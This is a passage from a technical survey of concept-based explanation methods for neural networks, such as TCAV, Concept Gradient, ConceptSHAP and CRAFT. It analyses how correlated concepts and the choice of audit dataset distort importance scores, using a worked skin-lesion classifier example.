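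They compared CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for colours that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so the CAV for "red" also stood for "not blue" and "not green". This also follows from the derivation, because r is negative for such pairs.

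Nicolson and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had high scores, although its CAV was only slightly similar to that of "triangle". The TCAV score counts only the signs of directional derivatives, so a small similarity can be enough to produce a high score.

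Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the second network classified all of these correctly. This shows that the network doesn't need red. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to use red. But red always indicated a triangle in the training images, so a network could give red some weight and still classify every striped triangle correctly. Testing the network on red squares would be more conclusive.

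For photographs, the best evidence comes from *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025). They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, and computed CAVs as differences of means. Beards and neckties often appear together in CelebA because both are common in pictures of men. The correlations among the labels and the cosine similarities among the CAVs both showed blocks of related attributes, such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open".

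They also used a generative model that turns representations back into pictures to show what a CAV contains. Moving a portrait's representation along the "necktie" CAV added a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. We would expect this if the CAV were the necktie's own direction plus a share of the direction of every attribute correlated with neckties.

In a further experiment, they put a timestamp on 40% of the portraits with blond hair and on 0.5% of the others, and trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the portraits with a timestamp and to a tenth of those without one. An explanation based on the timestamp's CAV also highlighted the box. When they removed the timestamp's CAV from the representation, the network's accuracy improved slightly on portraits with a timestamp but dropped significantly on clean portraits. Most portraits with a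 timestamp showed blond hair, so the derivation suggests that the difference of means also includes the direction for blond hair, and that removing it takes away information the network needs.

Erogullari and colleagues attribute the similar CAVs to overlapping directions inside the network, and propose a penalty that pushes the CAVs towards being perpendicular. But similar CAVs alone do not show that a network mixes up two concepts, because correlation between the labels can make the differences of means similar even if the network keeps the concepts fully apart. In layer A, the directions for ruler and pen mark are perpendicular, yet the CAVs are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

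### How much the scores vary

The effects described so far would remain even with unlimited data. With limited data, CAVs and TCAV scores also depend on which random images the auditor used. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) point out that an auditor might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

Under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV provably falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples used to compute it. In experiments that increased N from 10 to 300 and trained 50 CAVs at each value, this held approximately for networks that process images, tables, text, or images combined with text, and for several ways of computing CAVs. In a comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable CAVs for a given computing time.

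In most of these settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as N grew, because some inputs have a sensitivity close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can turn such a sensitivity from positive to negative, which changes the input's contribution to the score from 1 to 0.

Correlation between concepts can cause this even when the network clearly uses a concept. In the earlier suppression example, with a correlation of −0.5, the pen mark's sensitivity is exactly 0, but each run's estimate is slightly above or below 0 by chance. Because the slopes are the same for every image in the linear example, the TCAV score comes out as either 1 or 0 at random, however many images the auditor uses.

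Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images into several moderately sized batches, computing a TCAV score from each, and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of batches. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with this advice because smaller batches give noisier CAVs. For example, suppose a concept's sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when the CAV is based on all the images, so the estimate is positive 98% of the time. With four batches, the sensitivity is only one standard error above zero, and each estimate is positive 84% of the time. The average score moves towards 0.5, so a concept with a clear effect appears more neutral.

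Schnoor and colleagues propose using all the images for one CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. In one version, an input counts as 0.5 if its estimated sensitivity is zero, 0.84 if it is one standard error above zero, and nearly 1 if it is far above zero. Under their assumptions, each value is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For an input whose true sensitivity is zero, the gradual count reduces the variance from 1/4 to 1/12. More images would not reduce it further, because the scale becomes stricter as the estimate becomes more precise. A second version uses a more lenient scale that matches the average score from s batches, with about a third less variance.

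TCAV scores also vary between the layers of a network. For one class of shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, even though a probe could detect the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer. Such complete disagreement was uncommon, but for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in their artificial images, and for 14% in a network trained on photographs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. This can happen without any change in what the network does, as in layers A and B, where the regression CAV for the pen mark has a sensitivity of 1 in one layer and −1 in the other.

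Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on ISIC 2019 and computed CAVs for several possible distractions, including rulers. Probes detected these with 80–90% accuracy. For "ruler", however, the TCAV score indicated a positive influence on the melanoma score at one layer and a negative influence at a later layer. The two probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one layer over the other. Nicolson and colleagues draw no conclusion about rulers.

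More data or better averaging can make a score repeatable, but the score still won't measure a concept's effect with correlated concepts held fixed. If the network ignores the pen mark and the correlation is 0.8, the pen mark's sensitivity along the difference of means is still 1.6. With enough images, its TCAV score is 1 in every run, so it easily passes the significance test of Kim and colleagues. That test is meant to rule out meaningless CAVs, and the pen mark's CAV passes because it picks up the ruler, which the network does use.

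### Relative CAVs and other safeguards

Kim and colleagues knew that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. They regarded this as natural and proposed using it to make finer comparisons with relative CAVs. To compute one, an auditor trains the classifier to distinguish images of one concept from images of another, rather than from random images. For "striped", the comparison images could show dots and meshes.

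The derivation supports this idea to some extent. If ruler and pen mark are equally common, the difference between the mean representation of images with rulers and that of images with ink points along (a₁ + r × a₂) − (a₂ + r × a₁), which equals (1 − r) × (a₁ − a₂). The sensitivity is therefore proportional to

(1 − r) × (b₁ − b₂)

This is positive whenever the ruler has the larger coefficient, whatever the correlation, so the relative CAV ranks the two concepts correctly. At a correlation of 0.99, however, the factor 1 − r is only 0.01, and sampling error can easily reverse the sign. A third concept can also distort the comparison. If the network uses only body hair, and body hair correlates more with rulers than with ink, the relative CAV ranks the ruler above ink although the network uses neither. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe relative CAVs as most useful for finding which of several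 concepts matters most, not whether a concept matters at all.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where two concepts were correlated in training. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that matched the picture to varying degrees, then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see what it had learned. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the networks differed. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. But the test avoided the difficulty studied here, because Kim and colleagues computed the caption's CAV from examples in which they had shuffled all the other pixels, so the object was no longer visible. Auditors can separate printed words from the rest of an image this way, but they can rarely do the same for a concept such as a patient's sex.

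Nicolson and colleagues also think auditors should keep using CAVs. They recommend computing them in several layers, checking whether the similarities between CAVs match what one would expect, and keeping in mind that a high TCAV score may come from a related concept. The similarity check exposed a problem in their melanoma study. Regular and irregular blood vessels are opposites, so their CAVs should not be especially similar. But when the researchers used comparison images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, the CAV for regular vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other. They decided that they could not interpret the TCAV scores for these concepts.

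This kind of check can reveal a bad CAV, but like a probe's accuracy, it cannot show whether the network uses the concept. The skin classifier that uses the pen mark and the one that ignores it might differ only in their prediction-layer weights, in which case their CAVs would be identical.

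## Concept scores computed jointly

Probes and TCAV score one concept at a time, so an auditor can't use them to find out whether the pen mark matters once the ruler is accounted for. Several other methods score a list of concepts together. Most of these are equivalent or close to one of the rules from regression, so we can predict how they will handle correlated concepts.

### Concept Gradient

The coefficient of −9 in the earlier suppression example came from Concept Gradient, a method by Bai and colleagues. They train a copy of the network further to predict the concepts. They then compute the gradients of the logit and of each predicted concept at a given layer. Each gradient lists how fast the logit or concept rises with each number in the layer's representation.

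The joint version of the method finds one weight per concept, chosen so that the weighted sum of the concepts' gradients comes as close as possible to the logit's gradient:

logit gradient ≈ w₁ × ruler gradient + w₂ × pen-mark gradient

The weights are the coefficients of a least-squares multiple regression in which the observations are the numbers in the layer instead of the images. The separate version fits each concept's gradient on its own. For a concept that is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, this version gives the sensitivity along a regression CAV, up to a scaling factor.

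Layer B of the previous section shows what the joint version can correct. Its two numbers are ruler + pen mark and pen mark, and the logit is 2 × first − 1 × second. The ruler equals the first number minus the second, so the gradients are (1, −1) for the ruler, (0, 1) for the pen mark and (2, −1) for the logit. Scored separately, the ruler gets 1.5 and the pen mark gets −1, which has the wrong sign. Scored jointly, they get 2 and 1, because

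(2, −1) = 2 × (1, −1) + 1 × (0, 1)

These are the true coefficients, and the joint version also finds them in layer A. If the network ignores the pen mark, the mark's joint score is 0 in both layers. But the calculation requires a copy that recognises each concept by the right feature. If the copy learned to detect ink by looking for rulers, the two gradients would be nearly the same, and small errors in them could change the weights a lot.

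Bai and colleagues recommend the separate version, and their main evidence comes from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, they ranked 112 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, by score and measured what share of the attributes labelled as present were in the top 30. The top 30 contained 98.2% of them with the separate version and 31.5% with the joint version. A random ranking would put about 27% of them there, since 30 is 27% of 112.

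They conclude that separate scores agree better with human perception, but this doesn't show that the network relies on the attributes with high scores. Following earlier work, they assigned the attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species had the same labels. A method could therefore do well by listing the species' typical attributes, whether or not the network uses them. If a network recognised a bird by its yellow breast alone, an accurate conditional score for its yellow belly would be 0, but the test would count that as a mistake.

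Still, the joint version barely beat chance, so it may also have failed at its own task. Many of the 112 attributes are near-copies, such as yellow on neighbouring parts of the body, and this collinearity makes the regression coefficients unstable. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

A test on medical data has the same limitation. Bai and colleagues trained a network on 1,700 heart-attack patients to predict death, and scored eleven complications as concepts. A second heart attack scored highest (3.47) and chest pain after the attack scored lowest (−1.40). The scores largely fit the medical literature on how dangerous these complications are. But a network could predict deaths by other means and still produce scores in that order, because dangerous complications correlate with death.

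### Concept bottleneck models

Auditors can avoid estimating coefficients if the network contains them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then computes the class from those predictions. If the second step is a weighted sum, anyone can read the coefficients from the final layer:

logit = 2 × predicted ruler + 1 × predicted pen mark

These coefficients are exact, but they apply to the predicted concepts, and a network can use one concept to predict another. Suppose the model's pen-mark predictor responds only to rulers. With a correlation of 0.8, its best prediction is 0.8 × ruler, and the logit becomes 2 × ruler + 0.8 × ruler = 2.8 × ruler. Adding ink to the photograph would not change the logit, although the final layer gives the pen mark a weight of 1. The ruler's marginal score and its difference-of-means CAV also gave 2.8 earlier, but here the figure describes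 how the model responds to a ruler.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, show that this happens in practice. When they removed the bill from a photograph of a bird in CUB, the model still predicted attributes of the bill with high confidence. For two of the attributes, it did so even after they removed the whole head.

To control the correlation, the researchers generated images of three-dimensional shapes and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) appeared together. They then tested the models on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, while accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, icosphere accuracy fell at lower correlations. When the two shapes always appeared together in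 training, the model recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%, no better than guessing.

Correlation also affected concepts outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy fell to 44% for cubes and to 77% for cylinders, which were uncorrelated with both. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the model no longer learns when it can use the torus to predict the cube. Training a separate model for each concept raised accuracy for cylinders by 21 points but didn't help with cubes.

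An ordinary accuracy check doesn't reveal the problem, because the test images usually have the same correlations as the training images. Heidemann and colleagues therefore compare a concept's accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with its accuracy on images that contain exactly one. For strongly correlated pairs in CUB, accuracy was lower on the images with exactly one. But this comparison can miss a failure. In a dataset of German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 correlate at 0.64, and the model recognised the 1 about equally well in both groups of images. In an example image, however, removing the 1 hardly changed the prediction for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both predictions.

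A partial remedy is to give more weight in training to images with exactly one of the two concepts. This raised the accuracy for icospheres from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. It can't help at a correlation of 1, because no such images exist.

Some later models replace each predicted concept with a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can carry more information than a single value. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested whether concepts that go together get similar embeddings. In one dataset, every handwritten digit had its own colour, so "2" and the colour of the 2s always occurred together. CAVs matched every digit with its colour, but the embeddings did so for only 87% of the concepts. On the bird photographs, the relations between concepts changed noticeably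 when the researchers repeated the training, for both the CAVs and the embeddings.

Raman and colleagues regard similar vectors for concepts that occur together as a sign of quality, whereas Erogullari and colleagues regard them as a fault, because the two groups have different uses in mind. Raman and colleagues want to help an expert who corrects some of a model's concept predictions by filling in related ones automatically. If the expert confirms that a bird's wings and body are grey, for example, its tail probably is too. Filling in concepts this way raised bird classification accuracy when they measured relatedness by how often the labels occurred together, but lowered it by up to 10% when they used CAVs or embeddings. Correlation is useful for filling in concepts, but a vector for the wings that also contains the tail is misleading when the aim is to find out what a network responds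 to.

### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the Shapley value to concepts. They first define how much a group of concepts is worth:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

The concept scores measure how closely parts of an image match each concept's direction in a layer. A small network, trained to get the best accuracy from these scores, turns them back into a representation, which then passes through the remaining layers of the original network. Completeness is 0 if this accuracy is no better than guessing and 1 if it matches the accuracy of the full representation. ConceptSHAP then uses Shapley values to divide the completeness of the whole list among its concepts.

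An example by Yeh and colleagues shows why it can be necessary to consider concepts in groups. Suppose each concept is present in half the inputs, independently of the others, and the network's output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Someone who knows all the concepts but one can still only guess the output, so every incomplete group has a completeness of 0, and concepts scored one at a time would all appear worthless. If the concepts are instead added to a group in every possible order, the last one always adds the full 1. Each concept is last equally often, so five concepts would get 20% each.

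Apart from the measure of worth, this is LMG. Both rules start afresh for every group of concepts and look for the best prediction from that group alone, so ConceptSHAP shares LMG's treatment of correlated concepts. Take the invented skin classifier with jointly normal concepts and a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that it correctly flags every image with a logit above 0. Someone who saw only the ruler values could reproduce 93.3% of these decisions, which is a completeness of 86.6%. The pen mark alone gives 86.2% accuracy and a completeness of 72.5%. The Shapley shares are therefore

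ruler = (86.6% + 27.5%) / 2 = 57.0%

pen mark = (72.5% + 13.4%) / 2 = 43.0%

LMG gave 56.6% and 43.4% for the variance of the logit. If the network ignores the pen mark, ConceptSHAP still gives the mark 29.5%, because the mark alone predicts the decisions fairly well. ConceptSHAP therefore violates exclusion.

When Yeh and colleagues use the method themselves, they search for directions that together give high completeness instead of starting from labelled concepts. They penalize directions that resemble each other, which discourages near-copies, but two clearly different directions can still have correlated scores. Their formula also measures accuracy against the true classes, so a concept can receive credit for information that would correct the network's mistakes.

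### Sobol indices and independence

Another way to compute shares comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. A Sobol index measures how much of the output's variance is due to an input, and there are two common versions:

first-order index = variance of the average output for each value of the input / total variance

total index = average variance of the output when all other inputs are fixed / total variance

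An input's first-order index is the share of the variance it explains alone, and its total index adds the share from every interaction that involves it. This interpretation requires the inputs to be independent. When they are, the variance splits exactly into one part for each input and one for each interaction, and an input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index.

This doesn't hold when inputs are correlated. In the original example, the ruler's first-order index is 95.6%, the same as its marginal importance if the concepts are jointly normal. Its total index is 17.6%, the same as its conditional importance. The total index is therefore less than a fifth of the first-order index it is supposed to include. Neither set of indices adds up to 100%, and neither do the marginal or conditional scores.

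*CRAFT* (2022) finds concepts without labels and scores them with total Sobol indices. It describes a layer's representations as sums of a few directions, each with a strength of zero or more. For a given image, it multiplies each strength by a separate random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network on the result, and repeats this many times. The indices are calculated from how the output varies across these repetitions. Because the random numbers are independent of each other, the indices are valid even if the concepts are strongly correlated in the images.

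This also means that the correlation in the images has no effect on the scores. For an image with a ruler value of 1.5 and a pen-mark value of 0.5, the two terms of the logit are 3 and 0.5. The random numbers all have the same variance, so the output's variance is proportional to 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, and the indices are 97.3% and 2.7%. Averaged over all images, the squared terms are 4 and 1, which gives shares of 80% and 20% at any correlation. These are the PMVD shares for two concepts in a linear model, and a concept that the network ignores gets 0.

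CRAFT therefore avoids the problem of the cross term by computing its scores over a set of representations in which the term averages to zero. Whether this is appropriate depends on what an auditor wants to know. The scores don't measure how much of the variation in real images comes from rulers. Some of the representations are also unlike any real image, such as one with a strong ruler and almost no tick marks, and the network may respond to them in unusual ways.

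The indices have two other limits as shares. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the logit gets a positive score. And when concepts interact, the total indices count each interaction once for every concept involved. In the earlier example of a logit that is 2 only when ruler and ink are both present, the total indices are 52.6% for the ruler and 94.7% for the ink, although the two are independent. *FACE* (2025), a more recent method for finding concepts, uses the same indices. It presents them as better estimates of importance than TCAV and describes a Sobol index as a proportion of the output's variance. That is right for each concept separately, but the proportions need not add up to 100%.

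Another option is to randomise the concepts in the input. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single prediction by fitting a linear regression to the network's outputs for many altered versions of the input. In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) use a generative model to produce versions with specified concepts present or absent, such as the same street scene without the child. They checked the results with other models and found that, on average, 96.8% met the specifications. If the method switches concepts on and off independently, the labels in the regression are uncorrelated by design, and the rules for dividing credit give the same answer unless concepts interact. The generative model could still reintroduce correlation if editing one concept tends to change another.

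### An optimality theorem and its limits

For the last representation before the output, there is a theorem that seems to settle which importance scores to use. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, consider concepts that are directions in this layer, each with a strength for every image. The logit is then a constant plus one term per concept:

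term for concept i = strength of concept i × effect of its direction on the logit

They show that four popular methods reduce to these terms, up to constants. Occlusion sets a concept's strength to zero and measures how much the logit falls. Gradient × input multiplies the logit's slope for a concept by the concept's strength. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from zero to the actual strength. RISE averages the output over many random combinations of weakened concepts.

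"Optimal" refers to the results of three tests. The first removes concepts in decreasing order of importance, and a faster fall in the logit is a better result. The second adds concepts to an empty representation. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of the removed concepts' importance scores. In the image with terms of 3 and 0.5, removing the ruler first lowers the logit from 3.5 to 0.5, while removing the pen mark first lowers it only to 3. No ranking can do better than the one that starts with the largest term, and all four methods give this ranking.

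The theorem is correct but has little bearing on correlated concepts. The first two tests depend only on the order of the scores. When all terms are positive, squaring them preserves their order, so shares of 86% and 14% (the terms as fractions of their sum, 3.5) and shares of 97% and 3% (from their squares) are equally optimal. The third test requires scores that increase linearly with the terms. All three tests concern a single image, where there is no correlation and so no cross term to divide. Cross terms arise when an auditor wants to explain why the logit varies from image to image.

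The theorem also takes the directions and strengths as given. Suppose a method has found almost identical directions for "ruler" and "tick marks", each raising the logit by 1 per unit of strength. The same image representation could then be decomposed into one unit of each, or into two units of "ruler" and none of "tick marks". The logit is the same, but the scores are 1 and 1 in the first case and 2 and 0 in the second. Both sets of scores pass all three tests perfectly, because each test uses the same decomposition that produced the scores.

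The decomposition is also not always stable. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the images and compared the resulting directions, with lower scores meaning more stability. For three image networks, principal component analysis scored between 0.38 and 0.43, the factorisation CRAFT uses between 0.14 and 0.17, and clustering between 0.04 and 0.08. An auditor who repeated the extraction could therefore get different concepts, each with optimal scores.

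Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that methods of this kind usually can't reproduce a layer's representation exactly, so the terms add up to the logit for the reconstructed representation. If an image's true logit is 3.5 and its reconstruction gives 3.1, the terms add up to 3.1. They prove that if the logit can change by at most L for each unit of change in the representation, the typical error in the logit is at most L times the typical error in the representation. For earlier layers, where the path to the output isn't linear, they add a second limit that depends on how strongly the path curves.

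A small gap is a good reason to trust the total, but it doesn't help decide how to divide credit between ruler and tick marks, because both decompositions in the example leave no gap.

### Uncorrelated and perpendicular directions

Some researchers change the directions instead of the scores. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a module to the network that whitens a layer, which means making its numbers uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1. The numbers stay whitened under any rotation, so the module also rotates the axes to align each with a concept as closely as possible. An auditor can then read "ruler" from one axis and "pen mark" from another.

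The squared CAR scores described earlier use the same idea. If the layer contains only ruler and pen mark, the rotation that maximizes the total correlation between the axes and their concepts makes the axes identical to z₁ and z₂, the stand-ins that CAR scores use. At a correlation of 0.8, the shares are therefore again 61% and 39%.

However, like the stand-in, the "ruler" axis contains some pen mark, so moving a representation one unit along it raises the logit by 2.236 instead of 2. Two concepts that are correlated in the images can't both match axes that are uncorrelated in the same images. Whitening also changes the network, so the scores apply to the modified network rather than the original.

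Erogullari and colleagues adjust the CAVs without changing the network. Their penalty makes the CAVs more nearly perpendicular, and they try to keep each one a good indicator of its concept. They tested this on celebrity portraits and artificial birds. With the adjusted CAVs, they could add a single concept to a picture using a generative model. They could also remove an unwanted cue from a network with less damage to correlated concepts than with ordinary CAVs.

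Concepts can be correlated even when a network stores them in perpendicular directions. Layer A does this with ruler and pen mark, whose amounts correlate at 0.8. The adjustment works there because the perpendicular pair closest to the difference-of-means CAVs is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives the correct sensitivities of 2 and 1. An auditor would have removed the effect of the correlation without knowing its size.

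In layer B, the adjustment fails. More ruler moves the representation along (1, 0) and more ink moves it along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no perpendicular pair can match both. The pair closest to the difference-of-means CAVs gives the pen mark a negative sensitivity, although ink raises the logit. The method therefore works to the extent that the network stores the concepts in perpendicular directions. The successful experiments suggest that this was at least roughly true in their networks. Fel and colleagues consider it an advantage that CRAFT's factorisation doesn't require perpendicular directions, because networks may store several concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

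The table shows the joint methods' scores for the invented classifier at a correlation of 0.8. The Concept Gradient scores are coefficients, and the others are shares.

| Method | Closest rule from regression | Ruler | Pen mark | Pen mark if the network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Gradient, joint | Regression coefficient | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Concept Gradient, separate, layer B | None (depends on the layer) | 1.5 | −1 | −2 |
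| ConceptSHAP | LMG, with accuracy in place of R² | 57.0% | 43.0% | 29.5% |
| CRAFT's Sobol indices | PMVD for two concepts | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Variance shares after concept whitening | Squared CAR scores | 61.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |

### Whether the explanations reproduce the network's output

If concepts and their importance scores explain a network, someone who has them should be able to predict roughly what the network will answer. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods that find concepts without labels (*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, CVPR 2026). They multiplied each concept's strength by its importance score, added up the products for each class, and compared the results with the network's logits and probabilities.

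Kumar and Ahuja chose such a simple calculation because the computations in earlier tests had too much influence on the results. The test from the ConceptSHAP paper trains a small network to turn concept scores back into a representation. When they gave it random concepts and importance scores, one version still reproduced the network's top answer for 97.6% of the images, but it managed only 9% when given the network's own final weights, which are a perfect explanation. A second earlier test didn't use the importance scores at all, so randomising them made no difference. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure found no error for the perfect explanation and large errors for the random ones.

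The main comparison used a network that sorts photographs into 101 categories, with five concepts per category. The error is half the total difference between the true and reproduced probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible result.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top answer as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
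| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. Several reproduce its top answer almost every time but get its probabilities badly wrong. One reason they give is that most methods find a category's concepts using only images of that category, so the concepts describe other images poorly. Finding more concepts helped some methods, but others hardly improved or got worse.

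The best result came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each representation with a few active features from a larger set. But its reproduced probabilities were off by 0.195, and in a separate test with a network that estimates people's ages, it was off by 3.7 years on average. Sparse autoencoders may also merge correlated concepts. Only a few features can be active at once, so using one feature for two concepts that nearly always occur together leaves room for another feature. An auditor would then see one score for the two concepts, while a labelled audit would report two.

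CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance, but the test uses them as coefficients. In the invented classifier, the correct Sobol indices are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1, while the coefficients have a ratio of 2 to 1. Multiplying strengths by these indices would therefore give the wrong logits, even though the indices are correct. Some of CRAFT's error may come from this mismatch rather than from a poor choice of concepts. The result is still a fair warning, because a reader who sees a concept with a score of 80% may well use that score as a weight.

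Reproducing the output also doesn't show that the individual concept scores are right. When two concepts are near-copies, such as ruler and tick marks, an explanation that credits only one can match the logits almost as well as one that credits both.

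## How far the answer depends on the audit dataset

The shares in the previous sections depend on how strongly the concepts correlate in the audit images. An auditor who switches to another dataset can therefore get different shares from the same network.

### One network, three datasets

Suppose three clinics audit the invented skin classifier, logit = 2 × ruler + 1 × pen mark, each on its own photographs. In the first clinic, rulers and pen marks are uncorrelated. In the second, their correlation is 0.8 because doctors use rulers and pens on the same moles. In the third, it is −0.5 because doctors tend to use one or the other.

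| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of ruler and pen mark | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Variance of the logit | 5 | 8.2 | 3 |
| Ruler, LMG share | 80% | 56.6% | 87.5% |
| Pen mark, LMG share | 20% | 43.4% | 12.5% |
| Pen mark alone | 20% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Pen mark added last | 20% | 4.4% | 25% |

The pen mark's LMG share is more than three times as large in the second clinic as in the third. Each share is correct for that clinic's own images, but anyone who treated the shares as properties of the network would wrongly conclude that the clinics use different networks.

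PMVD gives 80% and 20% in all three clinics only because both concepts have a variance of 1 in each clinic. The variance of a yes-or-no label depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a network adds 1 to the logit for a ruler and 1 for ink, and the two are uncorrelated. If they are as common as in ISIC 2019 (13.6% and 2.5% of images), every rule that doesn't depend on order gives the ruler 83% of the variance. If each appeared in half the images, the ruler would get 50%.

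A difference in shares between two audits of one network is therefore not evidence that the network treats the concepts differently. Coefficients in raw units, such as the change in the logit when a ruler is present, are better for this comparison. But they can also differ between datasets if the list of concepts is incomplete. If the list contains only the pen mark, the pen mark's coefficient is 1 + 2 × correlation, which is 2.6 in the second clinic and 0 in the third.

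An auditor comparing two networks should at least use the same images for both, but the result can still depend on which images are used. For example, a second classifier might have logit = 2 × ruler − 1.5 × pen mark. On the first clinic's images, LMG gives the pen mark 36% of the credit in the second classifier and 20% in the original. On the second clinic's images, it gives the pen mark 28% in the second classifier and 43% in the original, so the order is reversed.

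Shares also differ between groups in real data. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, divided the R² of a regression for house prices in Melbourne among six predictors. For sales in February and March 2019, R² was 0.37 both within 25 km of the city centre and farther out. Distance to the centre contributed 0.19 of the 0.37 near the city but 0.03 farther out. They fitted a separate regression to each group, so the difference could come from buyers' preferences, the mix of houses, or both. When one network is audited on two datasets, the network stays fixed, although a non-linear network may respond differently to the same concept in different kinds of images.

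### One scene classifier, two image collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and again using Pascal (10,103 images), both public collections of photographs with labelled objects.

They first predicted the network's answers from the labelled concepts with a logistic regression, adding a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. These are the concepts with the largest coefficients for three of the scenes:

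| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The next test used NetDissect, a method that labels each neuron with the concept that activates it most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels depending on whether the dataset was ADE20k or Pascal. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

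Finally, they computed CAVs for 32 fairly common concepts. The classifiers behind the CAVs recognised the concepts well in both collections, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the distribution of the images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because the datasets also differ in which objects have labels. The penalty may add to the instability, since it tends to keep one of several correlated concepts and drop the others, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps. Some of the difference between CAVs may also be due to chance, given how much they vary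 with the choice of images. The experiment does establish that an explanation of this kind depends on the dataset as well as the network.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an audit dataset that resembles the network's training data. This avoids absurd explanations, such as citing dogs to explain a cornfield prediction, but it also preserves the correlations that make credit hard to divide. A hospital that wants to know why logits vary among its patients needs images of those patients. To separate the ruler's effect from the ink's, however, an auditor needs many images that show exactly one of them, even if such images are rare in practice.

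### Variance inflation

Even with the right kind of images, an auditor has only a sample of them. Sampling doesn't affect the coefficients in the invented classifier, because the two concepts completely determine the logit and a regression on a few images recovers 2 and 1 exactly. In a real audit, the listed concepts leave part of the logit unexplained, so the estimated coefficients vary from sample to sample.

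Correlation between the concepts increases this error. Let u be the unexplained part, with variance σ², and suppose that it is unrelated to the concepts. Let e be the part of the pen-mark values that the ruler values cannot predict. With standardised concepts and a correlation of r, e has a variance of 1 − r². Only e can separate the pen mark from the ruler, so the regression estimates the pen mark's coefficient from e alone:

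estimated coefficient = true coefficient + Σ eᵢuᵢ / Σ eᵢ²

The sums run over the n images. The last term is the error, and its variance is

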